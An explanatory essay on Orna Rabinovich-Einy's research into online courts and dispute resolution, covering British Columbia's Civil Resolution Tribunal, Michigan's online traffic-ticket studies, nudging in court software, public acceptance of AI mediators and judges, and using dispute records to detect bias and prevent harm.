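# Orna Rabinovich-Einy on designing accountable and fair justice technology

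## Online courts and the claim that justice can be both cheaper and fairer

Orna Rabinovich-Einy is a professor of law at the University of Haifa who studies how technology changes the way people settle disputes. She often writes with Ethan Katsh, an emeritus professor of legal studies at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a founder of their field. Much of their work concerns online courts and the dispute systems that companies such as eBay run for their customers. They argue that carefully designed software can make courts both cheaper to use and fairer. Much earlier writing on court reform assumed that improving one meant worsening the other.

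Alternative dispute resolution (ADR) means settling a dispute without a court judgment. Its main forms are mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides agree, and arbitration, in which a neutral person decides. Lawyers call the neutral person, whether a judge, arbitrator or mediator, the third party. Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling disputes through a digital platform, which a company or a court may run, with or without a human decision-maker. Katsh and co-author Janet Rifkin coined the term "fourth party" for technology that supports the third party or takes over the third party's work.

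ODR developed in online commerce in the mid-1990s, where a buyer and a seller might live far apart and disagree over a sum too small to sue for. Rabinovich-Einy was writing her doctoral thesis when eBay and a startup called SquareTrade set up an email system for such disputes. She told Dori (2019), in *75% of Lawsuits Will be Handled Online Within a Decade*, that it gave her a sense of people reimagining dispute resolution. Colin Rule and Chittu Nagarajan later built a system for eBay and PayPal that handled more than 60 million disputes a year. Software resolved the vast majority of them, according to Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2017) in *The New New Courts*, their article arguing for online courts.

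### What mediation cost

American courts had tried before to become easier to use. In 1976, more than a hundred judges, lawyers and academics met at the Pound Conference to discuss a court system that was slow, complicated and expensive. Frank Sander, a law professor, proposed a "multi-door courthouse" that would send each kind of dispute to the procedure that suited it. Over the following decades, courts added mediation and some arbitration to ordinary litigation.

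Supporters wanted mediation partly to lighten caseloads, but they also thought it better in itself. A judge can usually award only money, and often chooses an amount between the two sides' figures. A mediator can ask what each side needs and help them reach a deal that no court would order, perhaps one that includes an apology.

Owen Fiss, a law professor, argued in 1984 that settlements deprive courts of the cases through which they develop the law and declare public values. Other critics worried about the weaker side. Mediation gave the impression that legal rights hardly mattered, so people felt they could do without a lawyer. Yet both sides bargained with a judge's likely award in mind, which gave an advantage to whoever knew the law better. Because the sessions were confidential, outsiders could hardly check whether women, minorities or consumers were regularly getting worse deals.

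Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh summarize these criticisms as a trade-off between efficiency, which comes from flexible procedures that fit the case at hand, and fairness, which comes from consistency and due process. They add that mediation often fell short on efficiency too, because people still had to meet somewhere and rely on a mediator with limited time, and lawyers came to dominate the sessions.

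### From courthouse to platform

In *Digital Justice*, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2014) had already traced much of the trouble with courts and mediation to boundaries. They wrote that courts and mediators organize their work around physical boundaries (a room, a jurisdiction), conceptual ones (formal or informal procedure, resolving a dispute or preventing one), and psychological and professional ones. These boundaries help institutions cope with limited capacity and win legitimacy, but they also keep disputes out. Even a cheap mediation requires people to take the time to attend. Early online mediation changed little, since a human mediator did the usual job over a network. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh expected deeper change once computers processed information about disputes as well as carrying messages.

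By 2017 they envisioned three shifts. Cases move from the courthouse to a platform that people can use anywhere, at any hour. Work moves from people to software, which can explain the law in plain words, suggest settlement terms and perhaps one day decide cases. Courts, which have kept little data beyond judgments and case counts, begin to hold large datasets that they can study for unfair treatment or recurring problems.

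Most of the argument depends on shifting work from people to software. Paying a human adviser to adapt to each person's case costs money every time, and two advisers may say different things. A program can tailor its explanation to a person's answers at very little extra cost, and it gives the same explanation to everyone who gives the same answers. If that holds, a court can have some of mediation's flexibility while staying consistent, and people can check the records. The authors describe this as a potential benefit and warn that algorithms can also be biased or opaque. They had little experience to draw on, since their main example had only begun taking small claims that June.

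Putting forms on a website does not by itself make justice cheaper and fairer. England's Money Claim Online took roughly 60,000 claims a year, but a case went back to the traditional process if the defendant filed a counterclaim.

### Three layers of access

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh divide access to justice into reaching the legal system, using the law, and getting a just outcome. They borrow this scheme from the law professor Sagit Mor, who worked it out for people with disabilities.

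Court fees, lawyers' bills, travel and inaccessible buildings stop people from reaching the justice system. The case for software is simplest here, because a person who can file from home at night loses no wages and pays no fare. The authors also say that automation frees courts from the limits of space and human capacity, so they can process huge numbers of claims.

Using the law takes knowledge, language and some confidence. Court websites had long posted general information, but it helped only a little because people had to work out which parts applied to them. Guided questions identify the relevant parts for them. Ready-made answers help people who struggle to put a problem into words, and an open text box lets users add anything those answers leave out.

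A just outcome depends on what counts as a wrong under the legal rules and on who is practiced at using them. A repeat player, such as a debt collector that sues often, learns which procedural moves work. Fixed options on a screen leave less room for such moves, an idea that also shaped plans for a debt-collection pilot in New York. The authors also suggest that courts study the problems their software refers elsewhere, to find harms that the law does not yet cover. They raise the possibility of a system that could order a defendant to compensate people who had the same grievance but never sued, which would presumably need new legal powers.

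### A small claim in British Columbia

The most developed example in the 2017 article is the Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT), which the Canadian province of British Columbia created by statute. It opened in July 2016 for condominium disputes and a year later added small claims of up to C$5,000. Claimants whose disputes fall within its jurisdiction have to use it, mostly without lawyers.

Suppose someone has sold goods and the buyer has not paid. The seller starts with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous questionnaire in which each answer leads to another question or to a page of advice. In the tribunal's early years, a writer for the Legal Education Foundation, a British charity, worked through this example with Darin Thompson, a government lawyer who had helped develop the tribunal.

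After a warning about the deadline for suing, the two chose "seller" and reported that the buyer had not paid. They got two pages on why buyers withhold payment and what a seller can do about it. The next question, whether the buyer had started bankruptcy proceedings, was confusing, and Thompson accepted that the wording could be clearer, but it led to a useful reminder that there is little point in suing someone who cannot pay. Further questions covered whether the sale was of goods or services and whether the contract let the seller take the goods back. They then got advice that goods sold to consumers must last a reasonable time, so a seller of shoddy goods might owe a refund. At the end, the seller could demand the full sum, offer to negotiate or drop the matter. Choosing the demand produced a polite, firm letter that the seller could send after filling in the details.

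The seller needs to give the tribunal a name and pay only if the letter fails. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Fees* lists current online charges of C$75 for a claim of up to C$3,000 and C$125 for a larger one, plus C$50 for a decision. Responding online is free, and people with low incomes can ask for a waiver. The answers already given carry over into the claim form. The two sides can then negotiate online, and if they can't agree, a case manager tries to help them settle. If that fails, a human tribunal member decides, usually on written submissions, and a court can enforce the result.

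The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) records 35,146 uses of the Solution Explorer in the year to March 2025, of which 25% led to a claim. The tribunal infers that many people resolved their disputes on their own. It may be right, but others may have given up. The tribunal's *Small Claims* page also directs people who are defending a claim to the Solution Explorer, and they have no claim to file.

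Settlement figures also need careful reading. The Legal Education Foundation reported early on that about 15% of small claims reached adjudication, and inferred that up to 85% ended in negotiation or mediation. But according to the annual report, default and non-compliance decisions accounted for 39% of small claims in 2018/19. Most of these decisions now involve a respondent who never answered. By 2024/25 their share had fallen to 22%, while 23% of claims went to a final decision and 47% ended in agreement or withdrawal. That last category doesn't distinguish claimants who were paid from those who gave up.

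The promise to escape the limits of human capacity has fared worst. In 2017 the authors gave 60 to 90 days as the usual length of a case. HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) put the median small claim at 57 days. The tribunal's figure for 2024/25 is 198 days, though the two may not measure the same thing. The tribunal's own average for all disputes, which is a clearer comparison, rose from 150 days to 277 in two years. The tribunal blames rising volumes and a budget that did not keep pace.

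People still do most of the work behind the questionnaire. Salaries and benefits made up about 83% of the tribunal's C$14.6 million in expenses, and each closed dispute cost C$2,109. User fees covered about 4% of the total, so the process is cheap for the seller mainly because the public pays. The queue has since grown from 4,589 open small claims in March 2025 to the 6,735 reported in Civil Resolution Tribunal statistics for one month of 2026. A work stoppage probably added to it. The tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025) notes that unionized staff returned to work on October 27.

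None of this refutes the argument about the trade-off, since the delays arise at the stages where people, not software, handle the case. But it does mean that an easy application process can lead into slow middle stages. There is less evidence on fairness. In the tribunal's 2024/25 survey, 80% of respondents felt that it had treated them fairly, but only 4% of those invited replied. In *Civil Revolution*, Sykes, Dickson and colleagues (2022) surveyed 49 users and remarked on how little independent research existed.

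### Phones, kiosks and the digital divide

Online courts may exclude people who have no device or cannot use one well. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh replied in 2017 that phones had made this objection much weaker, citing an estimate that 84% of low-income people had access to a smartphone. Courts and legal aid centers could also set up kiosks with someone there to help. They thought access had come to depend more on age than on income, but accepted that some people would still be excluded.

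Two years later Rabinovich-Einy put less weight on phones, telling Dori that gaps in education and digital literacy remain serious even when every child has a phone. As a partial remedy, she pointed to British Columbia, where the tribunal tries to keep its language at a sixth-grade level.

Some newer evidence supports the second thoughts. *Online courts*, a 2025 handbook chapter by Mentovich and Rabinovich-Einy, cites research from the pandemic on people who joined video hearings by phone, often from crowded homes or without fast internet. Many found it hard to take part without interruption. The findings apply only partly to written ODR, where people can type an answer and come back later if they lose the connection.

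In British Columbia's survey, 25% of respondents had used a smartphone for their case, compared with 49% who had used a desktop computer and 43% a laptop. Fewer than 1% had used a public computer in a government office or library. About seven in ten respondents had a college or university degree, and a survey of users can't reach people who never managed to use the tribunal. Still, these numbers offer little evidence that phones and kiosks have brought in the people the objection is about. The tribunal also takes claims by mail, by phone and in person at 65 government offices, and these options may matter more for those people.

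### Three quarters of all cases?

In 2017 Colin Rule predicted to Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh that within ten years 75% of civil cases would be resolved through this kind of online process, leaving only very complex or valuable ones for face-to-face treatment. Rule had a stake in this prediction because he and Nagarajan had founded Modria, an ODR company, after working at eBay and PayPal. Tyler Technologies, which sells software to American courts, had just bought Modria and made Rule a vice president. In October 2019 Dori reported that Rabinovich-Einy herself forecast the same figure within a decade, but for all lawsuits.

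The number was less odd at the time than it may sound now. Rozenberg's *Justice Online* (2017) described a plan for an online court to resolve most civil disputes in England and Wales by 2022. By 2019, more than 50 American courts were using Matterhorn, a platform for cases such as traffic violations.

Rechtwijzer, a Dutch platform that Modria built with HiiL, a legal institute in The Hague, opened in 2014 for divorcing couples and later took on disputes between neighbors. Couples negotiated online with the help of alimony calculators, and a neutral lawyer reviewed their agreements. Although users rated it highly, it closed in 2017. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh list poor finances, low use and difficulty working with the justice system as reasons. Rechtwijzer was voluntary, whereas claimants in British Columbia must use the tribunal, which probably explains much of its volume.

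Then the pandemic moved millions of hearings online, mostly by video. Mentovich and Rabinovich-Einy distinguish these remote hearings, which keep the old procedure and change the medium, from ODR, which redesigns the procedure around the people who use it. In-person hearings have since resumed. They expect online proceedings to stay but give no percentage, and they describe court ODR as dealing mostly with small claims, traffic and family disputes. Rule was talking about ODR, and on those terms 75% by 2027 looks very unlikely. Rabinovich-Einy's version, as Dori reported it, was looser. Counting every case with a video hearing would bring the figure closer to 75%, but it would be little evidence that anyone had redesigned the court.

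## Building fair procedure into software, and what tests of it found

An online court that expects people to come without lawyers needs another way to protect the weaker side. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh look for that protection in what the software lets each side say, how it words the choices and which step comes first. Their most detailed example is a plan for debt collection in New York.

### A plan for New York's debtors

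When a creditor sues over an unpaid bill and the debtor never answers, the court usually enters a default judgment for the creditor without examining the claim closely. A New York courts commission on access to justice found default rates of 80 to 90% in debt-collection cases. The state then began designing an online alternative with the American Bar Association's Judicial Division. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh described the plan in 2017, drawing on an interview with David Larson, a law professor at Mitchell Hamline.

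Using the system would be voluntary. A debtor who chose to use it would start with guided questions like those in British Columbia, and the software would check the answers for an absolute defense, one that defeats the whole claim, such as having already paid. If the software found one, it would not let the debtor go on to negotiate. This would protect the debtor, since someone who owes nothing has little to gain from bargaining over how much to pay.

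Debtors without such a defense would negotiate directly with the creditor through drop-down menus of prepared messages. The designers chose the wording so that debtors would not give up their rights. All contact had to go through the platform, which would presumably stop a collector from pressuring the debtor by phone during the talks. The debtor could connect to legal services or ask for a mediator if the talks failed, or sooner.

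The order of steps addresses the old complaint that mediation favored whoever knew the law better, since debtors would learn of a defense before they started bargaining. The menus address the collector's advantage as a repeat player, because a debtor choosing from a list is less likely than one writing freely to admit something without realizing that it matters. But the menus also make it hard for debtors to say anything the designers did not foresee.

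Legal service providers objected that the system would help creditors at debtors' expense. They had some grounds for worry. The designers themselves argued that creditors would want to take part because debtors are more likely to honor an agreement than a default judgment, and several creditors had already shown interest. The designers replied that finding lawyers for the vast majority of debtors was unrealistic, and that the system would add to legal services without replacing them.

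Each side could be right about different debtors. Someone with a good defense who would otherwise have lost by default stands to gain a great deal. Someone who owes money the creditor would never have managed to collect may end up paying more than before. Whether that is harm is arguable, but a pilot could at least measure the effect. The designers had submitted a concept to the court in June 2017, but when the article appeared they were waiting for the court to invite bids from software companies, so there was nothing to measure yet.

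### Traffic tickets by text

Matterhorn, the platform for traffic cases, has produced results. J.J. Prescott, a law professor at the University of Michigan, developed it with a former student, and co-founded and partly owns Court Innovations, the company behind it. Prescott also co-wrote the two main studies below, the first of which discloses this interest.

A driver looks up a traffic ticket online, answers questions and explains in writing why the court should be lenient. A prosecutor or police officer adds a recommendation. The judge then picks from a prepared menu of outcomes, each pairing a fine with a final charge. Judges can sometimes depart from the menu but rarely do. Everyone writes at a time that suits them, so the judge never sees or hears the driver.

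Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy (2020), in *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable*, asked whether this changes who gets leniency. They compared 2,713 informal in-person hearings with 2,519 online ones, all from two Michigan district courts, one suburban and one urban. Drivers in either setting seldom contest guilt. They want a smaller fine or a lesser charge, which puts fewer points on their license. The authors adjusted for the offense, the judge, the driver's age, sex and race, the average income in the driver's zip code and changes over time. These gaps remained:

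| Gap after adjustment | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for Black drivers, compared with other drivers | $6.42 higher | $0.58 lower |
| Odds of a reduced charge for Black drivers, compared with other drivers | 36% lower | 5% higher |
| Fine for drivers over 35, compared with younger drivers | $5.36 lower | $1.31 lower |

The in-person gaps are statistically significant, but the age gap that remains online is not. Men and women did not differ significantly in either setting. Six dollars is about 4% of the average fine. The charge reductions probably matter more, because points can raise a driver's insurance premiums for years. The estimates are also imprecise. The sample included 1,064 Black drivers, and the standard errors imply that the racial gap in fines may have differed by about $2 to $12 between the two settings.

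The harder problem is that drivers chose whether to be heard online or in court. Black drivers made up 29% of those at hearings before Matterhorn arrived but only 15% of those who used it, so the Black drivers who went online may have been unusual. If the platform had drawn away Black drivers whom judges would have treated well anyway, the gap in the courtroom should have widened after it opened. The researchers found no significant widening. This is somewhat reassuring, but only 870 of the cases came from before the launch, so the test could have missed a modest shift.

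Two judges handled 97% of the online cases, so the gaps might also have been smaller online because those judges were fairer. But comparing the two judges' own in-person and online cases showed the same pattern. The researchers had no driving records, which judges may properly take into account. They therefore warn against treating the courtroom gaps as proof that judges were biased. The comparison suggests that something about the online process narrowed the gaps, but it can't establish this as a randomized trial could.

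It is also unclear what narrowed the gaps. The authors' main explanation is that text makes a driver's race and age less noticeable, although judges could still see names and dates of birth. But the odds of a reduced charge were on average more than seven times as high online as in person. A menu that leads judges to offer nearly everyone the same lenient deal could shrink the gaps even if the judge saw every driver's face. The authors accept that such changes in procedure may have contributed. A court would want to know which explanation is right before copying the system, because a video hearing hides little about the driver and needn't include a menu.

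On her project's website, Rabinovich-Einy says that text-based proceedings eliminated the racial disparities. The article's wording, that they reduce or eliminate apparent disparities, fits the data better.

Another result may be more relevant to New York's debtors, most of whom never respond. In earlier work that Mentovich and colleagues cite, Prescott found that people using the online process were 18.6 to 23 percentage points less likely to default, though some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who logs on to a court website. Prescott and Sanchez later studied a small-claims court that had introduced online proceedings. Defaults became less likely across all the eligible types of case, even among people who never used the platform, which is harder to explain by who chose to log on. One possible reason is that online cases freed up time at the courthouse for everyone else.

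### Being heard and getting in

Equal fines don't guarantee that people will feel fairly treated. Procedural justice is researchers' term for how fair a process seems to the people in it, including whether they were heard and treated with respect. Decades of research on courtrooms and police encounters tied it closely to legitimacy, the belief that an institution deserves trust and that its decisions should be accepted. People's sense of how they were treated often predicted legitimacy better than whether they won. A written process removes tone of voice, facial expression and the chance to answer back, so it might save people a trip to court but reduce their trust in the court. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh drew a similar lesson from an early survey of Matterhorn users, which pointed to a need for more personal cues from court officials or more back-and-forth.

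Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy, in *Legitimacy and Online Proceedings*, surveyed people who had dealt with traffic cases online. The data came from five courthouses in two Michigan district courts, according to the National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2024). They asked about procedural justice and added their own measure of access to justice. Each was separately associated with how legitimate people thought the system was. Access was the stronger predictor among people with lower incomes, and procedural justice was the stronger predictor among those with higher incomes.

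This makes sense if a morning in court means lost wages for one person and a minor nuisance for another. It also complicates the designer's job, because a live video call might help better-off users feel heard but make things harder for someone who can't take a call at work.

The study can't show that easier access causes people to trust courts, since someone who already trusts them may rate everything highly. Everyone surveyed had used the online process, so the results don't show whether the same people would have thought more or less of the court after a hearing in person. A speeding ticket also has low stakes, and people facing eviction might care much more about being heard, whatever their income.

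In Israel, Rabinovich-Einy, Ayelet Sela and Sivan Shachar studied a tribunal that heard appeals from businesses over COVID compensation. Written and video proceedings both did well on access and procedural justice, and participants saw video as slightly fairer. The work is still in progress, and business owners seeking compensation are quite different from the low-income litigants in Michigan.

### Who steers the litigant?

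Sela, a law lecturer at Bar-Ilan University, has also made the most direct challenge to the idea that fixed options protect people. Sela (2019) argues in *e-Nudging Justice* that no screen is neutral, because something has to come first on a list and something has to sit in the middle. People tend to stick with an option that is already selected, and a slider's starting point influences the number they settle on. Litigants without lawyers should be especially easy to steer, because they make rare and difficult decisions in a field they don't know.

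One of Sela's examples comes from British Columbia, where the Solution Explorer showed types of claim as a grid of tiles. A seller whose customer hasn't paid should choose the tile for buying and selling goods and services. But the tile for loans and debts was nearer the center, and its label also seems to fit. Sela suspects some people would click on it instead.

The suspicion is based on an experiment in which researchers showed people a grid of snacks they had already ranked and gave them little time to choose. People were 60% more likely to pick whatever was in the middle. They found their favorite only about 30% of the time when their least favorite was in a central position, compared with 91% when the favorite itself was in the center.

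Sela acknowledges that choosing a snack under time pressure is very different from filing a claim at home over several evenings, and presents most of these effects as things for courts to test. In the tribunal's own 2018 survey, though, nearly a third of respondents said the process was not easy to understand or use, and almost a quarter felt that the tribunal had not given them the information they needed to prepare. Bad layout may not be the cause, but plain language had evidently not made the process easy for everyone.

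The argument is a strong objection to the New York plan. If the first message on the debtor's menu offered full payment in installments and a request for proof of the debt came sixth, the menu would favor the creditor even if every word were accurate. Fixed options can protect a debtor from a collector, but they also give whoever writes them considerable influence over both, so legal service providers would have had reason to ask who was writing the list.

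Sela wants courts to help people think rather than push them toward particular choices, for example by setting out settlement offers side by side so that people compare them point by point. That works less well for the absolute-defense check, which would stop a debtor with a valid defense from settling for $50, even if the debtor sensibly preferred to pay and be done with it. It is hard to see how any design could protect debtors from bad bargains without some steering like this. A court can at least be open about the steering and test different versions of a menu to see whether people's choices change. The Michigan comparison could not show the effect of a menu because it covered the whole platform at once.

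### When software takes the mediator's or judge's place

In Michigan and British Columbia, a person still makes the decision. Rabinovich-Einy's current project is about what she calls dispute resolution automation (DRA), the shift of third-party roles from humans to algorithms. One question is whether people would accept this shift. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review the research so far in a 2026 chapter, *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*.

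Many of the studies find that people prefer a human to an algorithm, but the preference depends heavily on the task. People are more open to algorithms early in a case than later. It also matters whether a divorcing couple is arguing about money or something more emotional, and whether the software only helps them reach an agreement or imposes a result.

When people favor algorithms, they tend to cite accuracy, consistency and impartiality. In a survey by Benjamin Chen and Zhiyu Li, 87.7% of respondents thought machine learning would make legal outcomes more certain, including people who would still prefer a human judge. Humans score better on empathy and on giving people a chance to tell their story. Eiichiro Watamura and colleagues found that people saw a human judge as more empathetic than an AI one. The more empathy people saw in either kind of judge, the more they trusted it, and those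 with more trust also tended to be more accepting of the judgment.

One of the studies doesn't fit this division as neatly as the chapter suggests. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia as finding that people favored algorithms mainly for their accuracy. But their footnote describes people rating an algorithm as less fair than a human, with perceived accuracy accounting for 29% of that drop and the chance to be heard for only 2%. If the footnote is right, people rated the software as less fair largely because they expected it to make more mistakes. Their objection might then fade if the software proved more accurate, even if it seemed no warmer.

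Most of this research came before capable language models, and the authors think such models may make the difference between what people want from software and what they want from a person less clear. Earlier systems sorted claims and did calculations. A language model can acknowledge that someone is upset, rewrite an insult as a complaint and suggest a compromise. Jinzhe Tan and colleagues (2024) compared a model's mediation with that of humans. Evaluators rated the model's choice of when and how to intervene as equal to or better than the humans' in 62% of cases, and its messages in 84%. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a model draft statements of common ground for groups split over divisive issues. Group members preferred its drafts to those of trained humans, and their views moved closer together.

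Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results probably understate what a current one could do. But they don't show how people with something at stake would react. Tan's evaluators were not expert mediators and were judging messages in other people's disputes. Tessler's participants were discussing public questions and did not stand to lose money or custody of their children. The person who receives a message can feel that nobody listened even if an outside reader finds it kind and well phrased.

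Work by Eike Schneiders and colleagues suggests that people's response to legal advice depends on who they think wrote it, as well as on what it says. People were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but relied more on the lawyer when they did. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy mention the explanation that social norms lead people to think they should trust a human more, and norms can change. In the meantime, a court could hardly keep the source secret, so the result from people who didn't know it may be a poor guide to how litigants would respond.

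Replacing the menus with language models would also lose some of the menus' advantages. Officials can read every option on a drop-down list before anyone uses it, and Sela's tests are possible because everyone sees the same screen. A model that writes a new message for each person may be better at calming an angry tenant, but nobody can check all its wording in advance.

The authors' last question is what it would mean for people, and for society, to go through a legal dispute without ever dealing with a human third party. This question would remain even if the software performed as well as a person. Surveys of how many people would mind can't settle whether courts should offer a human anyway.

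## Using dispute records for oversight and prevention

Hardly anyone can check how well a human mediator works, because the flexibility and confidentiality that attract people to mediation also make it hard to supervise. Rabinovich-Einy called this mediation's accountability dilemma in *Technology's Impact* (2006).

Rabinovich-Einy (2010), in *Enhancing Accountability and Learning in Dispute Resolution Through Technology*, explained in more detail why mediation is hard to supervise. A supervisor normally needs a clear standard of conduct and some way to see what happened. But mediators make no decision that anyone could review, few rules govern how they intervene, and the talks are private. The written agreement would look the same whether a tenant gave in to a pushy mediator or freely chose the terms.

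The usual safeguards in mediation are the law and mediators' concern for their reputation and professional standards. In 2006 Rabinovich-Einy instead proposed "structural accountability", which makes oversight part of how a service runs. The service would collect and analyze a lot of information, limit mediators' discretion, allow monitoring and reward good work. She used SquareTrade, the startup that handled eBay's disputes, as a case study and considered it an incomplete version of the idea.

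She later pointed to two successful American programs, one for discrimination complaints at the Postal Service and the other an ombuds office at the National Institutes of Health. Both had put unusual effort into quality control. That fits her argument, but two examples aren't enough to show that quality control caused the success, and she accepted that there were other reasons for it.

### What a platform records

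An online mediation platform automatically stores every message between the parties and the mediator, along with any agreement, and a computer can search all of it at no extra cost. Rabinovich-Einy argued in 2010 that these records could expose incompetent or unethical mediators and reveal which techniques to teach new ones. Comparing many cases could also uncover bias in the process itself, regardless of the mediator. She wanted courts to study their results by type of case and characteristics of the litigants. In 2017, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh recommended checking how particular design choices affect outcomes for women, minorities and consumers.

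In an invented example, a court runs a platform for disputes over rental deposits. The platform records the language each tenant uses, the sum in dispute, every offer and the time of every reply. After a year, an analyst compares 1,000 tenants who used the site in English with 1,000 who used a translated version. Of the English users, 60% recovered more than half of the disputed money, compared with 50% of the others. The second group may have had weaker claims, so the analyst compares cases with similar sums and evidence, and finds that the gap barely changes.

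The analyst then looks for the step where the two groups diverge. Both ask for similar amounts and receive similar first offers, but tenants using the translation accept the first offer far more often. The deadline may be the reason. Timestamps show that translations take a day to arrive, and offers expire after 48 hours, so these tenants have half as long to think or get advice. For three months, the court tests a rule that starts the 48 hours when the translation arrives, applying it to a random half of the translated cases. If those tenants do better than the other half, the deadline was at least part of the problem. If they don't, the court has to look for another cause.

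This works only with a lot of cases. With 1,000 tenants in each group, the standard error of the ten-point gap is about 2.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 in each group, the standard error is about 10 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. A large platform could therefore find a biased deadline, but it could seldom identify one biased mediator with a modest caseload from statistics alone, so someone would have to read that mediator's transcripts.

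The court in the example also happens to know which language each tenant used, but to check for racial bias it would have to ask people their race, get it from another source or guess. A smaller payment also isn't always a worse result, since a tenant may accept less money in return for a good reference. As with the Michigan traffic study, the court can use the comparison to see where to look, but people still have to decide whether what they find is unfair.

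### The cost to confidentiality

People in mediation may privately tell the mediator the lowest sum they would accept, or admit a fault they would deny in court. They may say less if they know that a platform is storing what they say. Rabinovich-Einy had been writing about diminishing privacy in dispute resolution since the 2002 article *Going Public*. *An Information Flow Model of Online Mediation* treats the new ways of handling data as a question of self-determination as well as privacy.

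In 2010 Rabinovich-Einy suggested, as a first step, supervising a random selection of face-to-face mediations in real time. She thought recording all of them was neither realistic nor advisable. An observer could catch a bad mediator without a transcript of everyone's sessions, but would probably see too few cases to notice something like the translation delay. In the introduction to their 2017 book *Digital Justice*, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh argued more broadly that the field should relax its confidentiality practices so that people could study patterns across cases.

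Even where a complete record exists, outsiders may not be able to see it. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021) describes a model that uses a large marketplace's dispute records to help the staff who decide cases. The researchers could not release the data because of privacy concerns, and they could not test the model on similar data from elsewhere. They also warned that models like theirs can inherit the biases of the people whose decisions they learn from. An outside auditor would want to check for such bias, but the privacy rules that protect buyers and sellers would make that difficult.

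### From a complaint to its cause

Dispute prevention means using records of past disputes to remove the causes of future ones. Large organizations adopted the idea in the late 1980s, often for labor disputes, but they relied on what their dispute resolvers could remember, whereas software can search every case.

Suppose the same invented court finds that 40 tenants have disputed a $150 cleaning fee, all with one rental company. A common complaint can still be wrong, so a judge first has to decide whether the fee is lawful. If it is unlawful, the 40 tenants get back $6,000 in total, and the court could order the company to stop charging it. But another 860 tenants who moved out that year paid the fee without complaining. Unless they get refunds too, the company keeps $129,000 from an unlawful fee.

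Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh's idea of making defendants compensate everyone affected would cover the other 860, even those who didn't know the fee was unlawful. They suggested, more tentatively, that an online system could also require defendants to prevent the harm from happening again. Both ideas address a weakness of courts, which normally help only those who come forward. A class action can already win money for people who never sued, but only if somebody brings one.

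The dispute records would not be enough, though, because they identify only the 40 tenants who complained. The names of the other 860 are in the company's books, which the court would need the power to demand. The company would also need a chance to contest individual refunds, since some tenants may have agreed to pay for cleaning that the apartment needed.

### A patient with the wrong diseases

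Some problems never reach a dispute record. The main example in *Digital Justice* is Dave deBronkart, who had survived advanced kidney cancer. In early 2009 he copied his medical data from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston into Google Health, a service for keeping health records in one place. Google Health then listed him as having cancer that had spread to his spine, chronic lung disease, and other conditions. An alert warned that his blood-pressure medication needed immediate attention.

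DeBronkart had none of these problems. The hospital had sent Google Health its insurance billing codes, which do not match diagnoses precisely, and Google Health treated them as diagnoses. DeBronkart wrote about it on his blog, the *Boston Globe* put the story on its front page, and the hospital made sure it would not happen again. Separately, he found that his medical record wrongly described him as a 53-year-old woman.

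Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh stress that nobody had broken the law. Bad data had caused the trouble. They think such errors are common and people rarely complain about them. One study they cite found coding errors in 2.7% of nearly 11.9 million Medicare records, or about 321,300 records.

The deBronkart case supports prevention, because one repair to the data transfer protected every later patient. It gives weaker support for relying on dispute records, because deBronkart found the error himself and had an audience to tell. A patient who never looked at the data would not have known to complain. To catch errors like this, the hospital would have to check the medical data directly.

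The false medication alert was also an attempt at prevention. The authors compare prevention to a GPS that warns drivers of trouble ahead, but concede that a GPS can also cause trouble. They cite Apple's maps, which left motorists in Australia stranded for almost a day without food or water.

### Naming, blaming, claiming and preventing

In 1981 William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described how a dispute develops. People notice that something has harmed them (naming), decide who is responsible (blaming) and ask that person or organization to put it right (claiming). Many problems never lead to a claim.

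Katsh, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy (2025), in *AI and the Future of Disputing*, revise this sequence and add a stage of preventing, which they say AI makes possible. They draw on the history of ODR and the use of AI in healthcare. They argue that AI changes how individuals raise claims and how others deal with them, and lets institutions look across many cases for patterns and likely sources of conflict. They offer a way to understand disputes and do not measure how many AI has prevented.

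Preventing comes last in the new sequence, but it would spare the next patient from having a harm to name. That also makes its success hard to measure. According to *Digital Justice*, eBay received more complaints at a time when people needed fewer clicks to reach its Resolution Center. Presumably a company could also reduce complaints by adding clicks. A fall in disputes therefore can't show that prevention is working unless someone also measures the harm.

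### Nextdoor's crime reports

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh cite Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, as an example of dispute prevention by a private platform. Users of its crime and safety forum had been reporting people as suspicious mainly because of their skin color, and the company tried to measure this harm. It had already introduced a way to flag racial profiling, new guidelines and a warning screen, according to Nextdoor (2016).

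Splinter's *How Nextdoor reduced racist posts by 75%* reports that in April 2016 the company began testing six versions of its form for reporting a crime or suspicious activity. Some asked users whether what they had seen would still be suspicious if they ignored race. Others scanned the post for hundreds of terms and, if it mentioned race, asked for more detail about the person. MPR News' *Social network Nextdoor moves to block racial profiling online* (2016) reported that users then had to give two physical descriptors, such as clothing or a hairstyle.

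Reviewers from inside and outside the company rated the posts for profiling on a four-point scale, without knowing which form the writer had used. Posts written with the new form contained 75% less profiling than those from a control group using the old form. The number of posts that people started but abandoned rose by 50%.

A control group and blind ratings make this better evidence than a before-and-after count. But Nextdoor ran the test itself and assumed that the abandoned posts would have been offensive. Some may have been useful reports from people who lost patience with the form. The 75% figure also doesn't cover the conversations that followed a post. The New York Times' *Nextdoor Removes App's 'Forward to Police' Feature* later reported that users were still complaining of widespread profiling and racist remarks. Things might have been worse without the form, but a test lasting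 a few months couldn't show whether its effect would last.

Nextdoor's chief executive said he learned of the problem from a news article. The case is good evidence that changing a form can prevent harm, but not that a platform will find the harm by searching its own records.

### Who else could use the records?
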